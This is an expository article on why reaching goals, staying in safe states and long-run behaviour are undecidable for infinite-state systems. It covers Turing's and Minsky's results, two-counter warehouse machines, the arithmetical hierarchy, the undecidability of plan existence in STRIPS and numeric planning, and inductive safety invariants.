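# Why reaching goals, staying safe and long-run behaviour are undecidable for general infinite-state systems

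## Infinite-state systems and undecidable questions

An infinite-state system has infinitely many possible conditions, or states. Examples include a program whose counters can grow without limit and a network whose queues of unread messages can keep growing. People who build or study such a system usually want to know whether an agent in it reaches its goal, whether the agent stays inside a safe set of states, and how it behaves in the long run. Theorems in computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out, show that no algorithm can answer these questions correctly for every infinite-state system.

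Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, described idealised machines, now called Turing machines, that write symbols on an endless paper tape. Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every such machine, whether it ever prints a given symbol, which is a question about reaching a goal. He also proved that no machine can determine, for every such machine, whether it keeps printing figures forever, which is a question about long-run behaviour.

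### States, runs and policies

A transition system is a set of states with a rule that determines which states can follow which. The states that can follow a given state are its successors, and a run is a sequence of states, each a successor of the one before. A system is deterministic if no state has more than one successor, so that it has a single run from any starting state. It is finitely branching if every state has finitely many successors.

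An agent is the part of a system that chooses actions, and the environment is everything else. The agent's action limits the possible successor states, and the environment determines which of them follows. For example, a delivery robot chooses a corridor but doesn't control whether someone has locked the door at the far end. A policy is a rule that chooses the agent's next action based on what has happened so far. Once the policy is fixed, all remaining branching comes from the environment.

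An algorithm needs a finite input, so it cannot be given a list of infinitely many states, but a finite rule may generate them. A system is effectively presented if its states are finite texts and a program can compute the successors of any state from its text. If a state has infinitely many successors, the program lists them one after another. An algorithm that judges the system receives this program, the starting state, and a second program that recognises the goal set or the safe set. Turing's paper contains an early example. A person calculating on paper could stop after every step and leave a note explaining how to continue. The note and the symbols on the paper together form a single expression, which Turing called the "state formula", and each state formula determines the next.

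Without effective presentation, the theorems would be trivial, because nobody would expect a program to predict a system's distant future if no program could compute even one step. In the systems considered here, a program can compute each step, and the difficulty comes only from the unlimited number of steps.

Practical models can have infinitely many states for several reasons. A counter may have no largest value, and a message queue between two processes may have no greatest length. A stack, which holds unfinished procedure calls and gives access only to the top item, may have no greatest depth. In all these cases the state is finite at every moment, but its size has no limit. Real-valued quantities such as temperature or position are different, because a single real number may need infinitely many digits. A system with such quantities is effectively presented only if its states have finite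 descriptions, for instance as fractions.

A physical computer has finite memory, so it is a finite system. But one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible contents, far too many to check one at a time. Engineers also often want a guarantee that holds for any memory size. Both are reasons to work with the infinite model.

### Decidable and semi-decidable questions

A question in computability theory is a yes-or-no question with infinitely many instances, such as "does this program ever stop?", which has one instance for each program. The question is decidable if one program stops with the correct answer on every instance. It is semi-decidable if some program eventually confirms every "yes" and never confirms a "no", but may run forever when the answer is "no". Neither notion depends on the choice of programming language. The definitions of computation that logicians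 proposed in the 1930s all proved equivalent, and Post (1944), in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems*, wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that they capture everything a person could calculate by following fixed rules.

Post's example of a semi-decidable question is whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. A program can try all combinations of values in turn until it finds a solution, but if none exists, it will run forever. Post wrote that the problem "begs for an unsolvability proof", and Yuri Matiyasevich completed one in 1970.

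The solution, once found, is a certificate, meaning a finite piece of evidence that a program can check. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that semi-decidable questions are exactly those whose "yes" answers all have certificates. Given a program that checks certificates, another program can confirm any "yes" by trying all finite texts in turn until one passes. Conversely, if a program confirms every "yes", the number of steps it takes can serve as the certificate, which is checked by running the program for that many steps. Checking a certificate always ends, but finding one may take arbitrarily long, and a failed search is not evidence for "no" however long it has run.

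The standard undecidable question, called the halting problem, is whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose a program D always answered this question correctly. We could then use D to build a program G that takes the text of any program p and checks whether p stops when given its own text as input. G runs forever if D's answer is "yes" and stops if it is "no". When G is run on its own text, it therefore stops if D answered that it wouldn't, and runs forever if D answered that it would stop. D is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

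Turing's original proof has the same circularity, but the contradiction takes a different form. Turing imagined a machine that examines all machines in order and copies one digit from the output of each machine that prints forever. When it reaches its own description, it has to copy a digit that it has not yet written, so it gets stuck.

Halting is semi-decidable because running a program that halts will eventually confirm that it does. Non-halting is not semi-decidable. If some program could confirm every case of non-halting, one could alternate its steps with a simulation of the program under test. Eventually either the simulation would stop or the confirmation would arrive, which would decide the halting problem, and that is known to be impossible. Post proved more generally that a question is decidable exactly when both it and its negation are semi-decidable.

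Mathematicians show that one question is undecidable by reducing another undecidable question to it, using a computable translation that preserves the answer. For example, the halting problem reduces to Turing's question of whether a program ever prints 0. The translation takes any program and input, changes every instruction that prints 0 so that it prints some other mark, and then inserts an instruction to print 0 just before each point where the program can stop. The altered program prints 0 if and only if the original stops. An algorithm for the printing question would therefore solve the halting problem, which is undecidable, so no such algorithm exists.

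Translating halting into a new question proves that the new question is undecidable. Translating the new question into halting proves only that it is no harder than halting. A translation from non-halting into the new question gives a stronger result, that the new question is not even semi-decidable. All of Pérez-Acle's impossibility proofs about checking programs for safety, secrecy and responsiveness have this form.

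### A warehouse agent with two bins

Undecidability does not need a complicated system. Imagine an agent in a warehouse with two bins, A and B, each with room for any number of identical items. The agent can add an item to a bin, remove an item, and test whether a bin is empty. Its policy is a finite list of numbered lines, for instance these:

1. If A is empty, go to line 4. Otherwise remove an item from A and go to line 2.
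2. Add an item to B and go to line 3.
3. Add an item to B and go to line 1.
4. If B is empty, go to line 6. Otherwise remove an item from B and go to line 5.
5. Add an item to A and go to line 4.
6. Stop.

This program doubles the contents of bin A. Starting with three items in A and none in B, the agent empties A while putting six items into B, carries the six back to A, and reaches line 6 after 23 steps. A state consists of the current line and the two stock levels, so the starting state is written as (1, 3, 0). The system is effectively presented and deterministic, and it has infinitely many states because the bins can hold any number of items.

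A counter machine is a finite program with whole-number counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. The warehouse agent is a counter machine with two counters. Marvin Minsky proved that two counters are enough to simulate any program. The usual reference is his 1967 textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, but the theorem already appears in *Recursive Unsolvability of Post's Problem of "Tag"* (Minsky, 1961), with the same two kinds of instruction that the warehouse agent has.

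The proof can start from a Turing machine, which can run any program. Suppose that its tape carries only the symbols 0 and 1. Cutting the tape at the machine's reading head gives two halves, each of which can be read as a binary number whose last digit is the one nearest the cut. Moving the head one square doubles one number (adding 1 if the symbol that crosses the cut is a 1) and halves the other, dropping any remainder. Two counters can hold these numbers, and a third provides working space for doubling and halving. A machine with three counters can therefore simulate any Turing machine.

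The step from three counters to two is the ingenious one. If the three counters hold a, b and c, put 2^a · 3^b · 5^c items into bin A and keep bin B as working space. Every whole number above zero has only one factorisation into primes, so the single number determines all three counters. Lipton (2009), in *Minsky Did Theory*, walks through the operations for four counters, with the prime 7 for the fourth:

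- To add 1 to a, double the number in bin A, which is what the six-line program above does. To add 1 to c, multiply by 5 in the same way.
- To test whether c is zero, move all the items from A to B while counting them off in fives. The remainder needs no extra memory, because the agent can keep track of it by the line it has reached. The counter c is zero exactly when the remainder is not.
- To subtract 1 from c, divide by 5. If the division does not come out even, c was zero and the agent restores the original number.

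For example, counters holding 2, 1 and 0 become 2² · 3 = 12 items. Dividing 12 by 5 leaves a remainder of 2, so the third counter is empty. Adding 1 to the first counter changes 12 to 24, which is 2³ · 3.

In the 1961 paper, Minsky encoded the tape directly in one counter. If k is the number whose binary digits are on the tape and x is the position of the head, the counter holds 2^k · 3^(2^x). To write a 1 over a 0 at the head, the machine has to add 2^x to k. It replaces every factor 3 with a 5, and then every 5 with a 6. Since 6 is 2 · 3, this restores the factors of 3 and adds 2^x new factors of 2.

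This method is impractical because three counters holding ten items each become 30^10, or about 590 trillion, items in bin A. The programs are not especially long, however. According to Wolfram Science's *Universal register machines*, 4,694 instructions are enough for a universal machine with two counters, meaning one fixed program that can imitate any other when it starts with the right numbers. With three counters, 175 are enough.

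The machine has to start with "the right numbers" because two counters cannot do some simple calculations on plain numbers. *HAKMEM*, a collection of mathematical and programming notes from MIT (Beeler, Gosper and Schroeppel, 1972), records a proof that a two-counter machine cannot turn N items into 2^N. The University of Edinburgh's *two registers suffice* adds that such a machine cannot even square its input if both the input and the result must be plain numbers of items. Minsky's simulation works because it encodes both. The undecidability proof still holds, because the reduction is an ordinary program that can compute the coded starting number before the warehouse agent takes its first step.

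It follows that no algorithm can tell, for every list of instructions and every starting stock, whether the warehouse agent ever reaches a line that reads "stop". This result depends on the agent having two bins. Lipton points out that a machine with one counter is not universal, because it is a special case of a machine with a stack, for which the corresponding questions are decidable. The result also depends on the test for emptiness. Without it, the agent becomes a vector addition system, a weaker kind of machine for which some of the same questions are decidable.

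### Levels of undecidability

Some undecidable questions are harder than others. In the 1940s the logicians Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski independently found a way to rank them by the pattern of "there is" and "for all" in their definitions. The pattern must be followed by a condition that a program can check in finite time. Each rank has a letter and a number. The letter is Σ if the definition begins with "there is" and Π if it begins with "for all", and the number is how many alternating blocks the pattern has.

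| Level | Pattern | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | there is | There is a day on which the parcel arrives. |
| Π1 | for all | On every day, the bridge is open. |
| Π2 | for all, there is | For every letter there is a day on which a reply goes out. |
| Π3 | for all, there is, for all | For every street there is a day such that on all later days it has no potholes. |

The examples show undecidability only if there are infinitely many days, letters and streets. With finitely many, a program could check every case.

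Σ1 contains exactly the semi-decidable questions. Halting belongs there because it has the form "there is a complete record of the computation", and a program can check any proposed record line by line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* traces this formulation to Kleene's work of 1936. Halting is also as hard as any question in Σ1, because every other Σ1 question reduces to it. A program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until the question's condition holds will stop exactly when the answer is "yes". Logicians call a question complete for its level if it belongs to the level and every other question there reduces to it.

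The negation of a Σ1 question is Π1. Pérez-Acle's safety rule is of this type because it requires that, for every number of steps, the program has not performed the forbidden operation within that many steps. A single violation refutes the claim, but a run without violations so far does not prove it. The same paper's responsiveness rule is Π2, because for every input there must be a time by which the program has answered. Observation cannot generally prove or refute this rule, since the program may fail to answer a later input, and silence so far may only mean that it is slow. At Π3, finite observation cannot settle even the claim about one street, that it stays free of potholes from some day on.

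Each level contains questions that no lower level contains. For example, a hypothetical device that decided every halting question would make it possible to refute any false Π2 statement by searching for an input on which the program never halts. Even with this device, no procedure could decide all Π2 statements.

Turing's paper is consistent with this, although it argues that a machine able to tell whether any machine ever prints 0, a Σ1 question, could be used to tell whether a machine prints 0 infinitely often, a Π2 question. The argument uses copies of the machine under test in which another mark replaces the first 0, then the first two 0s, and so on. A supervising machine tests the copies one by one and prints 0 if it finds one that never prints 0. The supervisor therefore never prints 0 exactly when the original machine prints 0 infinitely often, so applying the tester to the supervisor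 answers the Π2 question. The argument is sound, but it requires the tester to be an ordinary machine that can run inside the supervisor, and no such tester exists. An outside device that answers questions only about ordinary machines could not be applied to a supervisor that contains the device.

Some questions lie above all these levels because they quantify over infinite runs instead of numbers or finite texts. A system that keeps branching can have more infinite runs than there are whole numbers, so no program can list them all. Questions of the form "there is an infinite run such that ..." make up the level Σ1-1, and those of the form "for every infinite run ..." make up Π1-1, if the rest of the question quantifies only over numbers. For example, whether an endless road network allows an endless journey that passes a harbour infinitely often is a Σ1-1 question. If the warehouse agent's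 program is deterministic, the agent has only one run from any given start, so questions about its behaviour from that start don't need to quantify over runs.

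## Reaching a goal: can, must, and always still can

Once a system branches, "the agent reaches its goal" can mean at least four things. Suppose that a run ends when it reaches the goal, and otherwise continues either forever or until it gets stuck in a state without successors. The four questions are then:

- Can: does at least one run reach the goal?
- Must: does every run reach the goal, whatever the agent and the environment do?
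- Always still can: whatever has happened so far, does some continuation reach the goal?
- Can force: does the agent have a policy that reaches the goal whatever the environment does?

A delivery robot in a small building illustrates the difference between "can", "must" and "always still can" reach a goal. The robot is in the lobby and has to reach an office. The office door sometimes sticks, so when the robot pushes it, the environment determines whether the robot gets in or stays in the lobby. Some versions of the building also have a ramp to the basement that the robot can go down but not back up, or a long, always-open corridor to the office.

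| Ways out of the lobby | Can | Must | Always still can | Can force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticking door | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sticking door and ramp | yes | no | no | no |
| Sticking door, ramp and corridor | yes | no | no | yes |
| Corridor | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With only the sticking door, the robot may push forever without success, but it can always still reach the office. With all three exits, a robot that takes the corridor is certain to arrive, but a robot can also roll down the ramp and stay in the basement. So neither "always still can" nor "can force" implies the other. "Must" implies both, and each of them implies "can".

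In *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions*, Rintanen describes a common standard for plans that corresponds to "always still can". Under this standard, a goal state must be reachable from every non-goal state the plan may lead to. This permits trial and error with no limit on the number of attempts, which the sticking door requires.

### Turning halting into a goal

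One construction reduces the halting problem to all four questions. Take any program M with its input.

1. Translate M into a list of instructions for the warehouse agent with two bins, and compute the coded starting stock, as Minsky's theorem allows.
2. Add a loading dock to the warehouse, away from the bins where the agent starts. Replace every line that reads "Stop" with "Walk to the dock and stay there". No other line takes the agent to the dock.
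3. Let the goal set consist of all states in which the agent is at the dock, whatever the bins contain.

The translation always finishes, because it only rewrites a text and computes one number. If M halts, the agent finishes simulating M and walks to the dock. If M doesn't halt, the agent moves items between the bins forever. For example, with three items in bin A, the doubling program now brings the agent to the dock after 24 steps.

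No algorithm can decide, for every effectively presented system, whether the agent reaches its goal, because such an algorithm would also decide the halting problem. The system used in this reduction is deterministic and has only one run, so all four questions have the same answer and the argument applies to each of them.

The agent in this proof follows known instructions without interference, and a program can easily check whether the agent has reached its goal. Undecidability therefore doesn't depend on a hostile environment or a vague goal.

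The construction proves that each question is at least as hard as halting. Their exact levels also depend on whether the environment can choose among infinitely many moves in a single step. Each question is complete for the level shown here:

| Question | Finitely many successors | Environment may pick any number |
|---|---|---|
| Can | Σ1 | Σ1 |
| Must | Σ1 | Π1-1 |
| Always still can | Π2 | Π2 |
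| Can force | Σ1 | Π1-1 |

### Some run and every run

"Can" is in Σ1 because a program can check, step by step, a certificate consisting of a finite run that ends in the goal. If a state has infinitely many successors, the certificate also records each chosen successor's position in the list of successors, so that the check still ends. The halting construction shows that "can" is also Σ1-hard, and therefore Σ1-complete.

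"Must" is in Σ1 by König's lemma, even though it concerns all runs, including infinite ones. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes König published the lemma in the 1920s. It applies to trees, which are structures that branch out from a single root. If a tree has infinitely many nodes and every node has finitely many children, then the tree has an infinite branch. The proof starts at the root, which has infinitely many descendants but only finitely many children, so at least one child must have infinitely many descendants too. The same argument applies to that child, and so on forever. The nodes chosen this way form an infinite branch.

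The runs from the starting state form a tree if each run is cut where it first reaches the goal. If every run reaches the goal, the tree has no infinite branch. By König's lemma it is then finite, so there is a number N such that every run reaches the goal within N steps. A program can follow all runs to depth 1, 2, 3 and so on, and answer "yes" at the first depth by which all of them have reached the goal. "Must" is therefore semi-decidable, and by the halting construction it is Σ1-complete. The lemma proves only that N exists. If a program could compute N, or any larger number, from the description of the system, it could decide the question by following all runs for that many steps.

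The same thing happens in term rewriting, where a finite set of rules replaces parts of an expression until no rule applies. *Degrees of Undecidability in Rewriting* (Endrullis, Geuvers and Zantema, 2009) proves that for a given starting expression, both "the rewriting can end" and "the rewriting must end" are Σ1-complete. Endrullis, Geuvers and Zantema explain that "must end" is in Σ1 because each expression allows only finitely many rewriting steps. Its obvious definition quantifies over infinite sequences of expressions, which would place it much higher, in Π1-1.

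### An environment that may pick any number

Changing one instruction removes the bound N. Suppose the warehouse agent first waits for a delivery, and the environment may put any number of items into bin A in a single step. The agent then removes the items one at a time and walks to the dock when the bin is empty. Every run reaches the goal, and a delivery of n items makes the run n + 2 steps long, so no fixed number of steps is enough for all runs. The tree of runs is infinite but has no infinite branch. König's lemma doesn't rule this out, because the root has infinitely many children. A program that follows all runs to ever greater depths would never confirm that they all reach the goal, although this is obvious to a person.

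No program can decide in general whether every run must reach the goal. Every Π1-1 statement can be written as "for every infinite sequence of whole numbers, a certain check accepts some finite beginning of the sequence", where the check is a program that always stops. Let the environment choose the numbers of a sequence one at a time. After each number, the agent runs the check on the numbers so far and walks to the dock if the check accepts. The agent never reaches the dock exactly when the environment's sequence is a counterexample to the statement. Every run therefore reaches the goal exactly when the statement is true, so "must" is at least as hard as any question in Π1-1. It also belongs to Π1-1, because its definition has the form "for every infinite run there is a step at which ...".

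In *Positive Almost-Sure Termination*, Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2023) credit this result to Ashok Chandra's 1978 work and to Apt and Plotkin's *Countable Nondeterminism and Random Assignment*, which studies a small programming language with this kind of unlimited choice.

Proofs that every run reaches the goal also need stronger tools in such systems. The usual method is to assign each state a value that falls with every step and can't fall forever. After the delivery, the number of items left works. Before the delivery, the value has to be larger than every whole number, so the proof uses ordinals, which extend the whole numbers past infinity and also can't fall forever. The first infinite ordinal, ω, works as the starting value for the agent with one delivery. If the environment also refills bin B with any number of items each time the agent removes one from A, and the agent has to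 empty B before it returns to A, the starting value has to be at least ω². Chandra showed, as did Apt and Plotkin, that no ordinal below the Church-Kleene ordinal, the first one too large for any program to describe, is large enough for all such systems.

No real lorry driver unloads an arbitrary number of items in one step. If the driver unloads one item at a time and may stop after each, every state has at most two successors and "must" is in Σ1 again. But the answer for this agent changes from "yes" to "no", because in one run the driver never stops unloading. An engineer may dismiss that run as unrealistic and consider only runs in which the driver eventually stops. This restriction is called a fairness assumption, and Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana explain that it has the same effect as letting the environment pick any number. Under such assumptions, "must" can be Π1-1-complete even though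 every state has finitely many successors.

### Always still can

"Always still can" has the pattern "for every finite run from the start, there is a finite continuation that reaches the goal". A program can check any given run and continuation, so the question is in Π2.

The proof that the "always still can" question is complete for Π2 starts from the question whether a program M halts on every input. That question is Π2-complete because any statement of the form "for every n there is an m such that ..." is true exactly when a program that receives n and searches for m halts on every input. The proof then uses a system with two phases. In the first, a number n starts at 0, and at each step the system either adds 1 to n or moves to the second phase. In the second, the system runs M on input n, and the agent walks to the dock if M halts.

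If M halts on every input, the goal is reachable from every state, because the system can leave the first phase at once and M eventually halts in the second. This includes every state on the run that keeps adding 1 forever, so that run is not a counterexample. If M fails to halt on some input, a run can choose that input, after which the goal is unreachable. The goal is therefore always still reachable exactly when M halts on every input. Finite branching makes the question easier for "must" but not here, since no state needs more than two successors.

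The warehouse agent can carry out this construction with two bins, but the number n has to be stored as 2^n from the start, because a two-counter machine can't turn n items into 2^n. The agent therefore starts with one item and doubles the stock at each step of the first phase instead of adding 1.

As with the responsiveness rule for programs, no program can confirm every "yes" to this question, and none can confirm every "no". A similar question in term rewriting, called confluence, is whether any two rewritings of the same expression can always be continued to a common result. Endrullis and colleagues proved that this question is Π2-complete even for a single starting expression, although the question of whether rewriting that expression must end is only Σ1-complete.

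### Forcing the goal

Suppose that the agent can see the current state and that the environment has finitely many replies to each action. If a policy always reaches the goal, König's lemma implies that the tree of runs under this policy is finite. This tree is a certificate, because a program can check that it includes one action for the agent at each point and every possible reply by the environment, and that all its branches end in the goal. "Can force" is therefore in Σ1, and the halting construction, in which the agent has no choices, shows that it is Σ1-complete. This holds even if the agent has infinitely many actions available, because the certificate includes only one at each point.

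The certificate is also a policy, written as a finite table that lists what to do after each possible history. If the agent can force the goal, a program that tries all finite trees will eventually find a policy that does so; otherwise, the program will run forever.

In a finite system, a program can answer the question for all states by working backwards. It marks the goal states, then repeatedly marks every state in which some action leads only to marked states, until nothing changes. The *Tutorial on Planning and Complexity* (International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling, 2006) calls this method backward induction.

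If the environment may pick any number, "can force" is at least as hard as "must", because "must" is the special case in which the agent has no choices. The marking procedure shows that "can force" is no harder than Π1-1. The agent can force the goal from the start exactly when the start belongs to every set that contains the goal states and every state with an action that leads only into the set. This definition quantifies over sets of states, each of which can be written as an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s.

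Such systems may have winning policies but no computable ones. In one game, the environment names any program. The agent replies either that the program stops within t steps, for a t it chooses, or that the program never stops, in which case the environment chooses t. The system then runs the program for t steps, and the agent reaches the goal if the result is consistent with its reply. An agent that always replies correctly wins, so the agent can force the goal. But every winning policy has to give correct replies for all programs, so a computable one would solve the halting problem.

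Noise and hidden information add further difficulties. In *On the Verification of Belief Programs*, Liu and Lakemeyer (2022) called their decidability results for robot programs with noisy actions and sensors "strongly negative", but they also found a decidable special case.

### Planning with objects and functions

In the branch of AI called planning, a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Researchers call the question of whether such a sequence exists "plan existence". In the basic version, every action has one definite result and nothing else changes the world, so "can reach the goal" and "can force the goal" mean the same thing. The input is a description in a fixed planning language instead of an arbitrary program, so plan existence is undecidable only if the language can express something like the halting construction.

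The classical planning language is STRIPS, in which a state is a set of facts such as "box 3 is on the table". Each action lists its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, showed that the decisive feature is function symbols, which build new names from old ones. With a function symbol s for "one more than", a finite language can name every whole number: 0, s(0), s(s(0)) and so on. Whether a plan exists is then undecidable, though still semi-decidable, even if no action deletes facts and each has at most one precondition.

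The warehouse agent fits within these limits. Let the fact state(1, x, y) record that the agent has been at line 1 with x items in bin A and y in bin B. The first two lines of the doubling program then become three actions:

- If state(1, 0, y) is true, add state(4, 0, y).
- If state(1, s(x), y) is true, add state(2, x, y).
- If state(2, x, y) is true, add state(3, x, s(y)).

The form of the precondition already tests for emptiness, because s(x) can't stand for 0. Old facts are never deleted, but they cause no errors, since each correctly describes an earlier moment. If we translate the remaining lines in the same way, a plan for reaching some fact state(6, x, y) exists exactly when the agent gets to line 6.

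Erol and colleagues took a more general route by proving that planning without deletions or negated preconditions is essentially the same as logic programming, where rules derive new facts from old ones. This let them apply results already known for logic programming. They also clarified that David Chapman's proof of an undecidability theorem, published in 1987, relies on function symbols. Some researchers had thought the theorem applied to actions whose effects depend on conditions, but such effects make no difference to whether plan existence is decidable.

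Without function symbols, and with finitely many named objects, there are only finitely many possible states, so plan existence is decidable. With infinitely many named objects, no function symbols and a finite starting state, plan existence is decidable if actions have neither deletions nor negated preconditions, and undecidable if the language allows either. Plan existence can also be decidable with function symbols, for example when actions have no deletions or negated preconditions and facts can be ranked so that achieving a fact depends only on facts of lower rank. If the goal has a highest possible rank, that rank limits how long a plan needs to be.

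### Planning with numbers

Many planning problems involve quantities such as fuel or money. In 2002 Malte Helmert examined which uses of numbers make plan existence undecidable, distinguishing six kinds of numeric goal, six kinds of numeric precondition and twelve kinds of effect, or 432 combinations. Helmert's part of the ICAPS tutorial contains the complete answer:

| What actions may do to numbers | When plan existence is decidable |
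|---|---|
| Nothing, or set them to constants | Always |
| Add positive constants, and perhaps also set constants | If the goal has no polynomial in several variables, and the preconditions neither compare variables with each other nor contain such a polynomial |
| Add and subtract constants, and perhaps also set constants | If the goal has no polynomial in several variables and there are no numeric preconditions |
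| Set them to the value of a polynomial | If neither the goal nor the preconditions mention numbers |

All the other cases are undecidable but semi-decidable. The proofs use three different problems. One is the halting problem for counter machines. Actions that add or subtract 1, with preconditions that compare a number with 0, can carry out the warehouse agent's instructions directly. Another is Hilbert's tenth problem, deciding whether a polynomial equation has an integer solution. To encode it, the planner has one variable for each unknown, starting at 0, and one action for each variable that adds 1 to it. If the goal is that the polynomial equals 0, a plan exists exactly when the equation has a solution in non-negative integers, which is also undecidable. No action has a precondition, so the undecidability comes entirely from the goal.

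The third is the Post correspondence problem, which starts from a finite list of pairs of words. The question is whether some sequence of these pairs, with repetitions allowed, gives the same text when the first words are joined together as when the second words are. In the planning version, two numbers store the two texts as strings of digits. Each action appends a pair by multiplying the numbers by powers of 10 and adding the new digits, and the goal is to make the two numbers equal.

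If actions only add or subtract constants and have no numeric preconditions, reaching a goal remains decidable, because the order of the actions doesn't affect what is possible. Ignoring the numbers leaves a finite graph of situations, and any plan is a path through this graph plus some number of trips around its loops. Checking whether some choice of trips gives the numbers the goal requires is an integer programming problem, which is decidable. A precondition such as "bin A is empty" defeats this method, because what is possible then depends on when each loop is taken.

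The undecidable cases depend on exact counting. In 2011, Siddharth Srivastava and colleagues introduced a model in which actions raise or lower numbers by unknown positive amounts, so the numbers can't serve as counters. Whether a plan exists is decidable in this model.

Later work has come close to finding the smallest undecidable case. In *Planning over Integers*, Gnad, Helmert and colleagues (2023) considered actions that only add or subtract constants and conditions that each concern a single number. They proved that plan existence is undecidable even with two numeric variables and one variable with finitely many values. Their proof uses the Collatz problem, which is whether one always reaches 1 by repeatedly halving a whole number if it is even, and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 if it is odd. John Conway proved in 1987 that for some rules of the same general type, no algorithm can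 tell which starting numbers lead to 1.

The planning task carries out such a rule in elementary steps. To apply the Collatz rule to 7, the actions subtract 2 from the first variable three times, leaving a remainder of 1, and count the subtractions in the second. The remainder means that 7 is odd, and the actions record this in the finite variable. They then raise the first variable from 1 to 3, add 6 for each of the three subtractions to reach 21, and add 1 to get 22, as the rule requires.

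The finite variable is necessary. *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) proves that plan existence is decidable with exactly two numeric variables and nothing else. With three numeric variables it is undecidable. With two, each state is a point in the plane, and the preconditions divide the plane into finitely many regions. The available actions are the same throughout a region, so only the agent's position can record which step of a calculation comes next. Helal and Lakemeyer showed that a search can represent infinitely many reachable points at once as evenly spaced sequences, and that such a search always ends. Their result doesn't apply to the warehouse agent because it has a line number in addition to its two bins.

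Planners still handle undecidable classes of numeric problems. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025) extends a planning method to problems with constant additions and single-variable conditions, and notes that such problems are undecidable in general.

Although a search for a plan may never stop, a planner can rule out some impossible problems in finite time. *An Introduction to Numeric Planning* (Gerevini and Scala, 2020) describes a simplified version of a problem in which each number becomes an interval that can only grow. Whether the simplified problem has a plan is decidable, and if it has none, neither does the original. But a plan for the simplified problem doesn't prove that the original has one. In the paper's example of a robot that waters plants, the simplified plan loads water once and pours it five times, because pouring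 never shrinks the interval of possible water levels.

An infinite state space can also arise from knowledge. In epistemic planning, actions change what agents know, including what they know about each other's knowledge, and this nesting has no limit. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) shows, by a reduction from the Post correspondence problem, that plan existence is undecidable even when actions leave the physical facts unchanged and their preconditions mention only what agents know about those facts, not what they know about each other's knowledge. The only exception is a single agent that always knows when it doesn't know something. Plan existence becomes decidable if plan length is limited, or if no two actions have preconditions that can be true together, which stops the states of knowledge from growing without limit.

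## Keeping a system inside a safe set

A system is safe if every run from its starting state stays inside the safe set. A run that gets stuck inside the set does not violate safety. A system is unsafe exactly when some run reaches a state outside the set, so safety is the negation of "can reach". Since "can reach" is Σ1-complete, safety is Π1-complete.

If the loading dock in the warehouse example is a forbidden area instead of a goal, the agent that simulates a program M is safe exactly when M never halts. Since non-halting is not semi-decidable, neither is safety.

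A finite run that leaves the safe set proves a system unsafe, but a run that has stayed inside so far doesn't prove it safe. Letting the environment choose among infinitely many moves raised "must reach" from Σ1 to Π1-1, but it leaves safety at the same level of undecidability because a violation is still a single finite run.

This definition is stricter than the everyday idea of maintaining something. In *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, Baral, Eiter and colleagues give the example of a customer service department that has to keep its inbox empty. The department can't stop new messages from arriving, so the inbox can't be empty at every moment, and if messages arrive fast enough, it may never be empty again. They propose a weaker standard, under which the agent must be able to restore the desired condition within k steps whenever the environment doesn't interfere for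 that long.

### Proof by inductive invariant

Engineers prove many infinite systems safe without following their runs. The usual tool is an inductive invariant, a set of states that satisfies three conditions:

- The starting state is in the set.
- No step leads from a state in the set to a state outside it.
- Every state in the set is safe.

The first two conditions guarantee that every run stays in the set forever, and the third then makes the system safe.

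Suppose a system starts at (0, 0) and at each step replaces (x, y) with (x + 1, y + x). Its run begins (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 6). If a state is safe when y is at least 0, the system is safe, but the set of all safe states is not an inductive invariant. It contains (−3, 1), and the next state, (−2, −2), is outside the set. The system never visits (−3, 1), but the condition on y alone doesn't exclude it.

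Adding the condition that x is at least 0 solves the problem. If x and y are both at least 0, then so are x + 1 and y + x. Checking one general step therefore proves something about infinitely many states. Finding the extra condition is usually the hard part.

Every safe system has at least one inductive invariant, the set of its reachable states. This is the smallest inductive invariant, and the largest is the set of all states from which no run leads to harm. Every other inductive invariant lies between the two.

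An invariant can serve as a certificate of safety only if a program can check it, so the fact that every safe system has an invariant does not make safety semi-decidable. The reachable set often fails this test, since a program can list the reachable states one by one but may be unable to recognise the unreachable ones. Even if a program can recognise the members of a set, it may be unable to check that no step leaves the set, because that condition covers infinitely many states.

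### Safe systems with no decidable invariant

An invariant can be much simpler than the reachable set. In the example, the reachable states lie on the parabola y = x(x − 1)/2, while the invariant is a quarter of the plane. However, some safe systems have no invariant that a program can recognise.

The proof needs two sets that no program can separate. Let A be the set of programs that stop and print 0 when they run on their own text, and let B be the set of those that stop and print 1. The sets have no member in common, and both are semi-decidable. Suppose that a decidable set C contained all of A and nothing from B. We could then write a program D that reads any text p and prints 1 if p is in C, and 0 if it is not. Consider what D prints when it runs on its own text:

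- If D is in C, it prints 1. It therefore belongs to B, but C contains nothing from B.
- If D is not in C, it prints 0. It therefore belongs to A, but C contains all of A.

Both cases are contradictory, so C doesn't exist. Logicians call such sets A and B recursively inseparable.

Now imagine a system that searches for members of A by running every program on its own text for longer and longer. Whenever it finds a member p, it may continue the search or begin a trial, in which it runs p on p's own text and enters a harmful state if p prints 1. This system is safe because it tries only members of A, which print 0.

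The state "the trial of p begins" exists for every program p, whether or not the system can reach it. An inductive invariant must contain this state for every p in A, because the system can reach it, but can't contain it for any p in B, because harm would follow. A program that decided membership in the invariant could therefore separate A from B, which no program can do, so every inductive invariant of this safe system is undecidable.

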